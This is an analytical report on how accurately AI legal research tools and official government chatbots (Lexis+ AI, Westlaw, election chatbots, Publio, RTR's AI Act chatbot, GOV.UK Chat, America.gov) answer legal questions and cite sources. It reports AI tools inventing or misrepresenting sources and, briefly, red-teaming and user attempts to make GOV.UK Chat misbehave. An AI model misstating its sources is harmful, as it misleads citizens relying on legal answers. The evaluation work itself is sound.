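When someone asked Lexis+ AI about the "moral wrong doctrine", it relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated concept with a similar name. Better retrieval might have prevented that error, but it would have helped less with Westlaw's tool, where the search often found useful documents that the model then misreported. One Westlaw answer stated that a court had recognised users' rights to what they made in the online game *Second Life*, when the court had only described an announcement by the defendant.

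Several errors concerned whether a rule was still law. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri ban on sleeping on state land as being in force, but cited the decision in which the state's supreme court had struck it down. The case existed, the link worked, and the decision discussed the ban, so a reader would have had to read as far as the outcome to notice the error.

Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing anything. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool added citations in a second pass and suppressed any case that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. If so, it left the incorrect statement in the answer but removed the citation that would have exposed it. A European system could make the same mistake if it filters superseded provisions out of its citations but not out of its prompt.

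### With and without retrieval

Magesh and colleagues also put the same questions to GPT-4 with no database, and it hallucinated more often than any of the three tools. But GPT-4 answered more of the questions, and when Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI answered, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Part of the benefit of retrieval in this test was that the tools more often gave no answer, or gave one without a source.

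The Harvard experiment on French law also gave a mixed result: retrieval reduced fabrication but not the number of inaccurate answers.

These results fit de Martim's claim that retrieval has moved the typical error from inventing citations to misusing real ones. A model supplied with documents has real sources to cite, so it is less likely to invent citations, but it can still rely on a document that doesn't govern the question or mistake one party's argument for the court's decision.

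AI tools were already misrepresenting real sources in 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case that made invented citations famous. The lawyer Damien Charlotin's online database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists ten fabricated authorities and seven misrepresented ones in that case. AI tools have also continued to invent material. Westlaw's tool quoted a paragraph of the bankruptcy rules that does not exist, and in 2026 Rao and colleagues still found commercial systems inventing web addresses.

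The evidence suggests that tools now invent fewer sources, so misuse of sources makes up a larger share of their errors. It is unknown whether misuse has become more common in absolute terms, because nobody appears to have asked successive generations of tools the same legal questions and sorted the errors by type.

### Counting invented citations in court

Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, collects court decisions that deal with AI-generated falsehoods. His database had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most of them involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). A separate British list reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) discusses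 what such a number can and cannot show.

It cannot show how often AI gets the law wrong. A case enters Charlotin's database only after a chain of events:

1. A model invents or distorts a source.
2. The person filing the document doesn't notice.
3. The opponent or the judge does notice.
4. The court finds or implies in a decision that someone relied on the false material.
5. Charlotin learns of the decision, which is easier in the United States because its court records are more accessible.

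The count leaves out errors that were caught before filing or never caught at all. It also can't be converted to an error rate, because courts don't record how many filings involved AI. A single case can contain one false citation or, like *Mata*, more than a dozen.

The count has been falling. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools, and does not think there are that many cases overall. But the count would also fall if users became more careful or if the errors became harder for judges to spot.

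Delays in adding cases to the database probably also exaggerate the fall. The database listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. Based on the November total and the quarterly figures, about 1,630 cases should date from before then, assuming the second quarter's cases were evenly spread. On that estimate, roughly 175 were added later, and the counts for the most recent quarters will grow in the same way.

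The types of error in the database have a similar bias. In *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*, an individual's analysis of the same data, Burton found that 91% of 342 American cases up to October 2025 involved invented cases or citations. A judge can discover that a case doesn't exist with one search, but has to read a real case to discover that it says something else, so this figure doesn't necessarily contradict de Martim.

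### Chatbots on voting rules

Most citizens will ask a general chatbot rather than a lawyers' database. The largest recent tests of chatbots on official rules concern American elections. Like the rules on treatment abroad, voting rules differ from place to place, change often, and can leave people worse off if they miss a condition.

de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, asked six models about voting in ten states in June 2026, with web search switched on. They had first compiled a full answer to each question from official sources, including deadlines and exceptions. A language model looked for possible problems in each answer, and human analysts then graded it.

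In English, 71% of answers were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete, 6% were outdated and 6% were inaccurate. An incomplete answer was essentially right, but a voter who followed it could still, for example, miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected. The answer about the hip replacement would also be graded incomplete. Many such answers would pass under the Stanford rules, and if incomplete answers are not counted as errors, the error rate drops from 29% to 12%.

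OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, and the other four models between 61% and 66%. DeepSeek's model relied on past elections in 20% of its English answers, and Meta's gave the wrong date for Election Day twice.

The models made these errors even though their answers cited mostly government pages, and de la Fuente and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's citation habits and its accuracy. They chose states with recent or disputed legal changes, so the error rates probably overstate the problem for the country as a whole. Because they asked each question only once, small differences between models mean little.

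In October 2026 the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots and AI search services. It took its questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, which are close to what people type. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics contained a wrong or outdated fact, but only 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into going on the wrong day. About a third of Claude's answers contained wrong or outdated facts, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

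Results can also depend on whether researchers use a chatbot's public website or its developer interface. AlgorithmWatch tested Gemini through the developer interface before three German state elections in 2024 and found that 45% to 60% of its answers were inaccurate. In a browser, Gemini blocked nearly all election questions, so ordinary users would rarely have seen those answers. De la Fuente and colleagues also used developer interfaces for five of their six models.

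Two other tests help explain why published error rates vary. In early 2024, testers rated chatbots' answers to voters' questions for Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, and a majority judged about half the answers inaccurate. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported on a study by the company Forum AI that graded election answers for bias and choice of sources as well as accuracy.

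| Test | What counted as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Proof News, early 2024 | Most testers rated the answer inaccurate | About 50% |
| AlgorithmWatch, 2024, GPT-4o | Inaccurate answer | About 14% |
| Forum AI, published May 2026 | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| The same answers | A failure on accuracy, bias or sources | 90% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 | Outdated or inaccurate | 12% |
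| The same answers | Outdated, inaccurate or incomplete | 29% |
| Gardner, October 2026 | A stated fact outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% |
| The same answers | Could mislead a voter | 5.9% |

Models have certainly improved since 2024, but the table can't show by how much. Its 50% and 14% figures, less than three years apart, come from tests that differ in their questions, graders and definitions.

A chatbot can also report its source correctly and still be wrong. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026, *The Washington Post*) analysed more than 3,000 guides that six chatbots had written for addresses across the United States. Many errors came from cited websites that were wrong and seemed to have been produced with AI. Those citations would pass an entailment test. A system that searches only official texts avoids this problem, which is a good argument for a closed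 collection.

### What carries over to EU law

The kinds of error apply to EU law better than the error rates do. A model that confuses a party's argument with a court's decision could make the same mistake with a judgment like *AF*, where the Court of Justice sets out each side's arguments before ruling. Outdated answers and missing exceptions are at least as likely in EU law, where the exception may be in another article and the final condition in national legislation.

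Many of the Stanford questions, however, depend on American precedent, such as what a court held or which of several appeal courts binds the user. A question about the cap on reimbursement should be easier for a system, because the answer is in a single numbered paragraph with an official identifier. The voting tests are closer to what a citizen would ask, but the chatbots tested were searching the open web. An assistant with a well-kept collection of provisions should do better on dates and sources, though not necessarily on exceptions.

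Models answered questions less well in Spanish, which is a concern for the European Union, with its 24 official languages. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked their questions in Spanish, the share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% to 55%, and every model did worse. The Spanish answers more often had the main point right but lacked the qualifications a voter needed. In Gardner's test, 32% of Spanish questions about voting got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Only 15% of the official sources cited in the Spanish answers were pages in Spanish.

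An answer in Polish may give a directive's rule without its exception even when it cites the Polish text, and error rates for English answers would not show how often this happens.

There are few direct tests on EU law, and none of the three discussed here shows what share of citizens' questions an assistant answers wrongly. Ford and colleagues checked whether retrieved passages supported answers about AI regulation, but not whether the answers were correct or complete. The evaluation of Maat was very small, and the Chat-EUR-Lex team published no accuracy figures. Researchers could measure the share of wrong answers by borrowing the method of the June voting study. They would first write out the full answer, with its exceptions and dates, then ask the question in several languages and count an answer as incomplete if someone who followed it could lose her reimbursement.

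## Three official assistants and how they were tested

A public body that builds an assistant can choose which texts it searches, so the assistant should avoid many of the errors that chatbots make on the open web. The EU's Publications Office, the Austrian regulator RTR and the UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) have built very different assistants on official texts. The Publications Office's Publio finds documents for the user to read. RTR's chatbot writes answers about one regulation, the AI Act, while GDS's GOV.UK Chat writes answers from guidance across the UK government.

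### Publio

Publio searches three collections on the portal of the Publications Office of the EU: EU publications, EU law and the directory of EU officials. Users can type or speak in English, French or Spanish. The portal's notice *Virtual assistant* (version of 11 March 2026) states that Publio does not use generative AI to write its answers and that all its messages come from templates.

Language models only help Publio to understand the question:

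1. A language-understanding service works out what the user wants and picks out search terms, such as a subject, an author or a date.
2. For more complex questions, a large language model refines those terms.
3. Publio starts one of four conversations: a search for a document, a person or an organisation, or a reply to a frequent question.
4. In a search, it shows the results and, if there are too many, asks the user to narrow them down.

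Staff at the Office write the replies to frequent questions in advance. The examples in the notice concern the portal itself, such as how to download a file.

If the woman who needs a hip replacement asked Publio about authorisation, it could at best lead her to the patients' rights directive, and she would have to find Article 8(2) herself. But Publio cannot misstate the article; it can only make search errors. For example, according to the notice, Publio recognises the years in the Spanish phrase "entre 2016 y 2017" but not in "entre el año 2019 y 2020". If Publio misses the dates, the user gets too many documents, which is easier to notice than a wrong sentence about the law.

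### The Publications Office's trial of generated answers

Between November 2024 and March 2025, the Publications Office of the EU tested versions of Publio and the portal's search box that wrote answers. The Office's *Study on Interoperability of Public Institution Chatbots* (2025), written by the consultancy Deloitte, describes the trial.

The trial system searched EU law in force, EU publications and the directory of officials. It used GPT-4o-mini, the small model that also generated the EUDial dialogues. For each question, the model chose a collection to search, and could then rephrase the question, search again or answer. Users could ask for a simple, standard or detailed answer.

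The Office set five acceptance criteria: traceability, multilingualism, usability, latency and performance. Traceability came closest to attribution. It required a label showing that AI wrote the answer, and it required sources, which the Office graded on three levels:

- **Not met:** answers appear without sources.
- **Potential to meet:** sources appear only sometimes, or the links do not work.
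- **Met:** both Publio and the portal show sources for their answers.

The definition of the lowest level is followed by "(hallucination)", which suggests that an answer with a source cannot be a hallucination. An answer with a misgrounded citation would therefore get the top grade. For example, the system could tell the woman that she needs no authorisation, link to the Directive and pass.

The performance criterion covers whether the system generates answers at the right times and takes the last three exchanges into account, but it doesn't cover correctness either. Only the usability criterion deals with the content of the answers, and only in the part that covers whether a summary is complete and loses no information.

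During the trial, the developers reduced the list of sources to those the answer used. They had a language model name its sources, and a program hid the others. The shorter list is easier to check, but it depends on the model identifying its sources correctly, and models sometimes cite passages they did not rely on.

The developers also sorted questions into types and decided how the system should respond to each. The table shows some of them.

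| Type of question | Example from the study | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | A request for the EU's data protection regulation | Ordinary search, with no generated answer |
| General | Support programmes for students | An answer with sources |
| Dated | Belgium's unemployment rate in 2023 | An answer from the latest document published in that year |
| List | Laws related to data | An answer, with a warning that the list may be incomplete |
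| Calculation | Belgium's average GDP over ten years | A general answer without a confident figure |
| Legal | How an organisation can comply with data protection law | An answer, with a disclaimer |
| Outside the collection | How to grow mushrooms | No generated answer |

Legal questions were a separate type because exemptions and links between sections of a law can require an expert's interpretation. If a legal question had no clear-cut answer, the system was to give a general answer instead of a yes or no. Someone who asks whether she needs authorisation would find a partial answer that names the missing condition more useful than a general one with a disclaimer.

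### Why the latest document of the year is the wrong source

The rule for dated questions wrongly treats the year a document came out as the year it describes. Belgium's unemployment rate for the whole of 2023 cannot appear in a document published in 2023, because the year had not ended. Another example in the study is the question of who was president of the European Commission in 2019. Jean-Claude Juncker held the post until the end of November and Ursula von der Leyen took over in December, so the latest document of that year would probably name only her.

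The rule suits law even less, because the provision that applies in a given year usually comes from an earlier document. A patient who had surgery in Germany in 2018, like the one in *AF*, needs the Directive of 2011, but the latest document from 2018 on healthcare abroad might be a report or a brochure. A question about the rules on summer time in 2018 could lead to a publication about the Commission's proposal to abolish them, which the EU has never adopted.

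The legal part of the collection also contained only law in force, so it lacked the right text for any question about an act that the EU had since repealed. A system that answers questions about the law on a given date needs the text as it stood on that date, including acts since repealed.

One of the study's sample questions for this type is when the AI Act was "enforced". The question contains no year, so the rule does not apply to it, and "enforced" could mean either entry into force or application. One of the study's listed next steps is to use metadata for questions like this one.

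### Two rounds of testing

In the first round, 12 testers completed about 140 test cases, and the developers opened 34 tickets for defects and change requests. The same testers then completed about 160 cases, which led to 17 tickets, so the rate fell from about one ticket per four cases to about one per nine.

The number of tickets does not give an error rate, however, because some tickets concerned labels or translations, and a single ticket could cover a fault that affected many answers. The study does not report how many answers were correct, and it mentions a set of benchmark questions with reference answers only as a proposal for the next stage.

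The testers did find substantive errors. According to the Publications Office of the EU, wrong answers often came from outdated documents or arose in follow-up questions. The second round's achievements include a fix for outdated sources, but the remedy listed for wrong answers is a disclaimer. Very large chunks also made answers less relevant, especially for legal texts, where the necessary context may be spread across a document. The immediate remedy for this was also a disclaimer.

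For a public version, the developers proposed larger changes. They could split legal texts according to their structure, in line with earlier research on retrieval, and have the assistant recognise CELEX numbers and dates in a question. They also suggested a "deep search" button that would make the model read a whole document, which might take minutes. A full reading could catch an exception elsewhere in the same act, such as Article 8(2), but not the national law that applies it.

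Publio and the portal sometimes gave different answers to the same question. To prevent this, the developers stored each answer and reused it when someone entered exactly the same question. They left the decision about how long to keep stored answers for later tests. A fixed period would not be enough for legal answers, because the law may be amended before it ends.

Deloitte concluded that further investigation was needed to determine how, if at all, legal content can benefit from language models. The Publications Office of the EU later presented the design on a web page, *Ability of chatbots to provide deduced and summarized answers (Q&A)*, which does not announce a public service. The Office still had the March notice on its portal in late July 2026. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have released generated answers to the public.

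### One question to RTR's chatbot

RTR, Austria's broadcasting and telecommunications regulator, runs an advice service on the AI Act called the AI Service Desk. Its chatbot is in German, and RTR's *AI Act Chatbot* describes the answers as initial assistance without legal consequences. The chatbot runs open models on a single server, and RTR has published the code, so another regulator could copy the design.

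RTR's technical documentation, *RAG Chatbot*, contains a sample question that a small company might well ask: "How can I implement AI competency in my company?" RTR's legal documentation, apparently written before the amendment of July 2026, covers three relevant parts of the Act. Article 4 requires companies that provide or use AI systems to ensure that their staff know enough about AI. Article 3(56) defines AI literacy, and recital 20 gives background.

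The question goes through six steps:

1. Before anyone asks anything, RTR divides the Act into articles, recitals and annexes, and its own material into topics such as FAQs. Chunks should have 500 to 1,000 characters, so RTR splits long provisions further by subject. Article 3, which contains all the Act's definitions, is one of these.
2. For each chunk, RTR enters cross-references by hand in an annotation tool. The chunk for Article 4 could, for instance, point to recital 20 and to the definition in Article 3.
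3. The chatbot turns the question into a vector and ranks the chunks by their similarity to it.
4. It adds the cross-referenced passages to the chunks it has found.
5. It passes on as much text as fits within 22,000 tokens, or roughly 88,000 characters.
6. The language model writes an answer with numbered notes and a list of sources.

RTR's early tests showed that similarity search alone may miss the definitions and recitals needed to interpret a term. The cross-references in step 2 address this problem, which other systems leave to the search. A lawyer who knows the Act can link Article 4 to the relevant definition once, and the link will help answer every later question about Article 4. This is feasible for one regulation but would be much harder for all of EU law, and someone has to review the links after each amendment.

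The limit of 22,000 tokens is generous enough to fit about 88 chunks of 1,000 characters, though the cross-referenced passages also take up space. RTR chose this limit to suit the model and the server's graphics card.

The prompt in step 6 tells the model to answer "based exclusively on the provided sources", to avoid speculation and to cite its sources in every answer. It also tells the model to leave out general phrases and legal disclaimers, the opposite of the Publications Office's approach. The documentation does not describe a program that checks whether the model followed these instructions.

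The prompt includes a sample answer to show the format, and one of the sample's notes cites "Art 175 EU AI Act", though the Act has only 113 articles. The citation is a placeholder, but a small model may copy details from an example, and the chatbot relies on the model rather than code to write the names of its sources.

### What the black and grey sources mean

Under "Relevant Sources", the chatbot lists the passages it found, each with a percentage. The passages it passed to the language model are in black, and lower-ranked ones that did not fit within the limit are in grey.

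From this display, a developer can see which part of the system to repair, and an attentive reader can see which provisions to read next. Suppose the company gets an answer that mentions Article 4 but not the definition of AI literacy. If the definition is in black, the model received it but did not use it. If it is in grey, retrieval found it but the limit kept it out. If it is in neither list, retrieval failed.

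But black means only that the model received a passage. The answer may be based on three of the passages in black and on none of the dozens of others. To find which passage supports a sentence, the reader has to use the numbered notes, which the model wrote.

The percentages are also easy to misread. They are cosine similarities to the question, so 80% does not mean that a passage is 80% likely to be relevant, let alone that it supports the answer. In RTR's simplified example, which uses vectors of two numbers, "rose" and "cow" are 63% similar.

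RTR's list contains both articles of the Act, which are named by number, and RTR's own explanations, which are labelled "AI Service Desk". However, similarity alone determines their order, so an FAQ can appear above the provision it explains.

### How RTR tested the chatbot

RTR tested the chatbot on a pool of questions, each with the relevant sources and a reference answer. According to the grading prompt, the questions come from a textbook on EU AI law. The company that developed the chatbot knew only half of them. This was a sensible precaution, because a system that does much better on the known half has probably been tuned to those questions.

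RTR tested retrieval and answers separately. For retrieval, it compared the sources the chatbot found with the expected sources in the question pool. If the sample question were in the pool and its expected sources were Article 4, Article 3(56) and recital 20, a search that returned only Article 4 and recital 20 would have found two of the three expected sources.

For answers, GPT-4o compared the chatbot's text with the reference answer and chose one of four grades:

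1. Both answers contain the same information and reach the same legal conclusions.
2. Both reach the same conclusions, but one covers more legal aspects.
3. One covers more aspects, and these may create a contradiction.
4. The legal conclusions contradict each other.

RTR calls the second grade "excessive answer", which suggests that the chatbot said too much, but the definition only requires one of the two answers to cover more than the other. A chatbot could get this grade for adding a useful detail or for leaving out an exception. Splitting the grade into these two cases would make it a test of completeness.

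GPT-4o also received only the question and the two answers, without the Act or the passages the chatbot had retrieved. It could therefore assess whether the chatbot agreed with the textbook, but not whether a numbered note supported the sentence it was attached to. An answer with the right conclusion and the wrong citations could get the best grade.

For the separate style grade, the prompt tells GPT-4o to mark an answer as poor if it refers to the EU's data protection regulation or any other law besides the AI Act. But a company that trains its staff to use AI on customer data may need such a reference. In the healthcare example, the equivalent rule would penalise an answer about the Directive for mentioning national law.

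The documentation describes how RTR tested the chatbot but gives no results. It does not state how many questions were in the pool, how often the search found the expected sources, or how many answers received each of the four grades.

The test also has to be updated when the law changes. If RTR has not revised the textbook's answers since the amendment of July 2026, a chatbot that correctly gave the new date for high-risk recruitment software would contradict the reference answer and get the worst grade. RTR's documentation does not explain how it updates the pool, the chunks or the cross-references.

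### How GOV.UK Chat prepares its sources

GOV.UK Chat covers far more subjects than RTR's chatbot, from childcare to driving licences. It uses only guidance published on GOV.UK, the UK government's main website, and does not search legislation or court judgments. GDS started with more than 700,000 pages and removed document types that were likely to contain personal data or were otherwise unsuitable for a chatbot. DSIT said in October 2025 that about 100,000 pages remained, split into about 700,000 chunks.

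The Government Digital Service (GDS) splits each GOV.UK page into chunks along its headings. After a similarity search, it re-ranks the chunks using a weight for each document type. GDS staff reviewed every document type on GOV.UK to set these weights, which favour more current and relevant content. This resembles the weighting that Ford and colleagues gave to enacted law, but GOV.UK Chat searches only guidance, so it cannot rank a statute above a page that explains the statute.

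Each chunk reaches the language model with labelled fields, including one for the page's description and one for the headings above the chunk. A sentence such as "You do not have to pay" means little without the heading that shows who "you" refers to.

Before any search, a language model classifies each message. Greetings, requests for advice and questions about guidance are each handled differently. After the model writes an answer, another check screens it for problems such as unsuitable language or personal advice.

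GDS assesses changes to the system against six criteria:

- **Groundedness:** the answer strictly follows the retrieved GOV.UK content.
- **Relevance and answer rate:** the answer addresses the question, and the system handles questions outside its scope correctly.
- **Factual accuracy:** GOV.UK sources confirm all the facts.
- **Factual completeness:** the answer includes all necessary details.
- **Reliability:** performance and answers are consistent.
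- **Reputational safety:** the system avoids inappropriate or inaccurate content.

GDS assesses completeness as a separate criterion, which the Publications Office's traceability test and RTR's four grades both lack. It combines automatic scoring by language models, manual review by experts, and monitoring of live conversations. It also tests the search on its own with standard retrieval measures. DSIT's record describes test questions paired with ideal answers, but the questions and answers were not public, so outsiders could not repeat the tests.

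### Two pilots and a score of 90%

The Government Digital Service (GDS) piloted GOV.UK Chat on the web, starting in 2024, and in the GOV.UK app for four weeks in 2025, according to its *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

| | Web pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions asked | 23,838 | 2,670 |
| Answers reviewed for quality | 1,084 | Answers to 1,338 questions |
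| Survey responses analysed | 576 | 45 |

GDS reports that accuracy rose from 76% in its earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics. It credits its data scientists and better language models, without separating their effects. It also does not say whether the two figures come from the same questions, so the 14-point difference is only a rough measure of progress.

The pilots are large, but GDS reviewed only a fraction of the answers, which is normal. A random sample of 1,338 answers would have a margin of error of less than two percentage points. The division of work between the experts and the automatic tools is a bigger source of uncertainty, because language models and human experts can disagree considerably about whether an answer is correct.

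Assessors rate an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards for published GOV.UK content. By contrast, the Stanford test of legal research tools could pass an answer that omitted an exception. GDS says many of the inaccurate answers covered only part of a question, but it does not publish how many of the remaining 10% were incomplete and how many were false. The breakdown matters because a false answer is usually more dangerous than an incomplete one.

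The chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure refers only to the answers it gave, about 79 out of 100 such questions got an accurate answer, 9 got an inaccurate or incomplete one, and 12 got none. GDS tried to increase the answer rate by having the chatbot ask for clarification when a question was ambiguous.

GDS also states that GOV.UK Chat scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on questions about government, but gives no figures for those assistants. In a follow-up survey, 73% of app users found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied. Those percentages match 33 and 29 of the 45 survey responses from the app pilot, so they are weak evidence of what users in general think.

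GDS accepted an average answer time of 10.7 seconds for the sake of accuracy. The Publications Office set a target of under four seconds for its trial, which leaves little time to verify citations before the user sees the answer.

GDS opened the chatbot to all users of the app on 26 March 2026 and announced it on 14 May. By then more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). GDS reported the same level of performance as in the recent pilot, again without giving figures. In August it still described the chatbot as experimental in *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026).

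Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords in March 2026 that user testing and "independent evaluation" were used to assess the chatbot. The outside help that GDS describes was mostly with safety. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tried to make the chatbot misbehave, and GDS reports that the chatbot's safeguards stopped all 508 attempts by pilot users to do the same. Experts from other departments helped assess the answers, but GDS does not mention an accuracy test by anyone outside government.

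### An outside test on tax

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance for people on low incomes, ran its own test of GOV.UK Chat in May 2026, asking it a series of common tax questions. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes three of the answers.

The first answer was good. Asked whether someone with £5,000 of bank interest needed to file a tax return, the chatbot correctly explained that savings income requires a return only if it exceeds £10,000. It added that other circumstances might require one and described how the tax authority collects tax without a return.

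The second answer was wrong. LITRG asked whether capital gains tax would be due on a house given to a sister, and the chatbot replied that it would not. Tax law generally treats a gift as if the giver had sold the asset at its market value. If the house is a second home that cost £150,000 and is now worth £250,000, the giver may owe tax on a gain of £100,000 despite receiving nothing.

The third answer was misleading. Someone with a pension of £33,000 asked whether they had to give back their heating payment, and the chatbot began with a clear no. But the £35,000 limit applies to total taxable income, so a person with another £3,000 of taxable income would be over it. The chatbot then suggested checking this and linked to the right guidance, but a reader who stopped after the first sentence would not have learned that other income counts.

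LITRG's results suggested an accuracy below 90% for tax, though LITRG does not report how many questions it asked or how many answers were wrong. It acknowledges that its sample was much smaller than GDS's and covered only tax, so the test doesn't disprove the official figure. Both could be right if the chatbot does better on other subjects. Tax was among the subjects people asked about most after the soft launch, so a weakness there would affect many users. *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (Tax Adviser, July 2026) presents LITRG's findings and is not a second test.

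### What accuracy against guidance leaves out

LITRG does not report which page the assistant used for its answer on capital gains, and the error has at least three possible causes. The search may have missed the page on gifts. The model may have had the right page and misread it, for example by applying a rule for one kind of recipient to another. Or the page it used may not have covered gifts to a sister.

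GDS's tests are designed to detect the first two but would be less likely to detect the third, because GDS checks facts against GOV.UK. If the guidance leaves out a condition, as AskEP's post on healthcare abroad did, an answer that also leaves it out can count as grounded, accurate and complete.

To test for this, GDS would need experts to write some of the ideal answers from the legislation, without looking at the guidance first. Every difference between an expert's answer and the chatbot's would point to an error by the chatbot or a gap in the guidance. Finding gaps in the guidance would help even people who never use the chatbot, since an editor could correct the page.

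Answers can also be out of date because the guidance is. GOV.UK's publishing system sends each new or updated page to the chatbot's index, which ensures that the chatbot has the latest page but not that the page reflects current law. If the law changes on 1 April and a department revises its page on 10 April, answers can be wrong for nine days while every automatic check passes. None of the six criteria covers this problem, and GDS does not describe testing the chatbot with questions about dates before and after a legal change.

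Tests of single questions may also miss errors that build up over a conversation. The user guide, *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), explains that the chatbot uses earlier messages to interpret new ones, and that clearing them before changing the subject will make answers more accurate. The Publications Office's testers also found wrong answers to follow-up questions. GDS reviewed 419 whole conversations in the web pilot but does not publish separate accuracy figures for first and later questions.

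Even when GOV.UK Chat answers accurately, it links the user to guidance rather than to a legal provision. This is enough for someone who wants to know how to apply for childcare, but a taxpayer in a dispute about a gifted house would still have to find the rule in the legislation, which the assistant does not search.

### America.gov

The US government launched a similar assistant, America.gov, on 29 September 2026. Scribner (2026), in *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website*, reports that, according to the site, every answer comes from official government websites, with links to the originals. The assistant uses the models Grok and Gemini, according to the US government's chief design officer. Oberoi (2026), in *The US government now has an AI chatbot*, reports that it draws on more than 29,000 official sources and that users can upload a PDF from an agency and ask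 about it.

Associated Press reporters tried America.gov on launch day. Its chatbot first contradicted President Trump's claims about fraud in the 2020 election, but while Trump was still speaking at the launch, it began refusing such questions as political (AP report carried by ABC News, *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements*, 2026). The official sources are very unlikely to have changed in that time, so the operators presumably changed the chatbot's rules. Test results for such a system should therefore include the date, the time, the chatbot's instructions and its sources. The government does not appear to have published any accuracy tests of America.gov.

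### What each body tests

The table covers the tests each body describes, including those without published results. "Support" means that the cited source backs the statement, and "currency" means that the answer reflects the law on the relevant date.

| Body | Retrieval | Support | Completeness | Currency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publications Office, 2025 trial | Testers' feedback, no benchmark | Only whether sources appear and open | Whether summaries lose information | Testers' feedback, no set of dated questions |
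| RTR | Retrieved sources against expected ones, no results given | No separate test | Against a reference answer, but omissions and additions can get the same grade | No test described |
| Government Digital Service | Standard search measures, no results given | Against retrieved guidance, no separate figure | Against guidance, no separate figure | No test described |
| LITRG | No separate test | No separate test | By tax specialists, three answers described | No separate test |

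## Whether readers check sources, and who is responsible for errors

GOV.UK Chat and RTR's chatbot both show their sources, but a source protects a reader only if she opens it and understands what she finds. Studies of general chatbots and search engines suggest that most readers don't open the sources.

### How often people open a source

The most realistic figures come from people's ordinary browsing. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a generated summary above the search results. Participants clicked a source cited in the summary on about 1% of visits to these pages.

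Even on pages without a summary, the panellists clicked a search result in only 15% of visits, compared with 8% on pages with one. They also ended their browsing session more often after seeing a summary (26% of visits, against 16% without one).

People check more often when a study asks them to rate answers. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 participants each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in the answers. They hovered over a citation in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or about 10%. Hovering only displayed the web address, so they probably read the source less often. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students judged the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The rates for hovering over references and clicking them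 were highest with ChatGPT, at about 22% and 12%.

People say they are more careful than this. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly, and only 39 said they never verified answers. But people who rarely check answers can still truthfully say they sometimes do.

In the same survey, 39% said important subjects prompted them to check. People with a legal problem have more reason to open a link than a student judging an answer about autumn leaves, so these rates may understate how often they check. The Government Digital Service could measure how often users of GOV.UK Chat open links, but its reports on the pilots give no click rate.

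### Citations raise trust even when they are wrong

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 Americans answers that Google's AI Overviews gave to nine queries, such as how often adults need vaccines. Participants who saw reference links trusted the answers more than those who saw none. The increase was no smaller when the links were broken or invented.

The effect was larger among people with less education. But it was statistically significant for only three of the nine queries, and healthcare, vaccines and tax were not among them, so it may be weaker for some subjects that citizens ask official assistants about.

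Ding and colleagues got a slightly different result when they replaced some citations with random ones taken from other participants' questions. People trusted those answers less than answers with valid citations. Once participants had checked a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations (7.55 out of 10 against 7.73, not a significant difference). Random web addresses often look out of place, which may explain why people noticed them.

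Neither experiment separately tested misgrounded citations, which are probably harder to notice. If the woman opened Article 19 of Regulation 883/2004 to check a claim about planned surgery, she would find an official text about treatment in another member state and might well feel reassured.

In an experiment by Warren and colleagues with 5,151 people, sources and confidence labels affected first impressions of a chatbot. The effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct, but a patient who asks about her coverage may not find that out until her insurer refuses to pay.

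### Ways of showing a source

The simplest way to show sources is to list them at the end of the answer. GOV.UK Chat's developers first used such a list to see which pages the system had selected as relevant. Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that test users also followed the links when they wanted more detail or reassurance, and the team turned the list into a feature called "check this answer".

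In August 2026 the Government Digital Service described how it had adapted the design for phones. New users see three screens that explain what the chatbot is for, encourage them to check its answers because AI can make mistakes, and describe how the service uses their conversations. Every answer has links to the source guidance, so readers can easily reach the right page, but they still have to find the right sentence on it.

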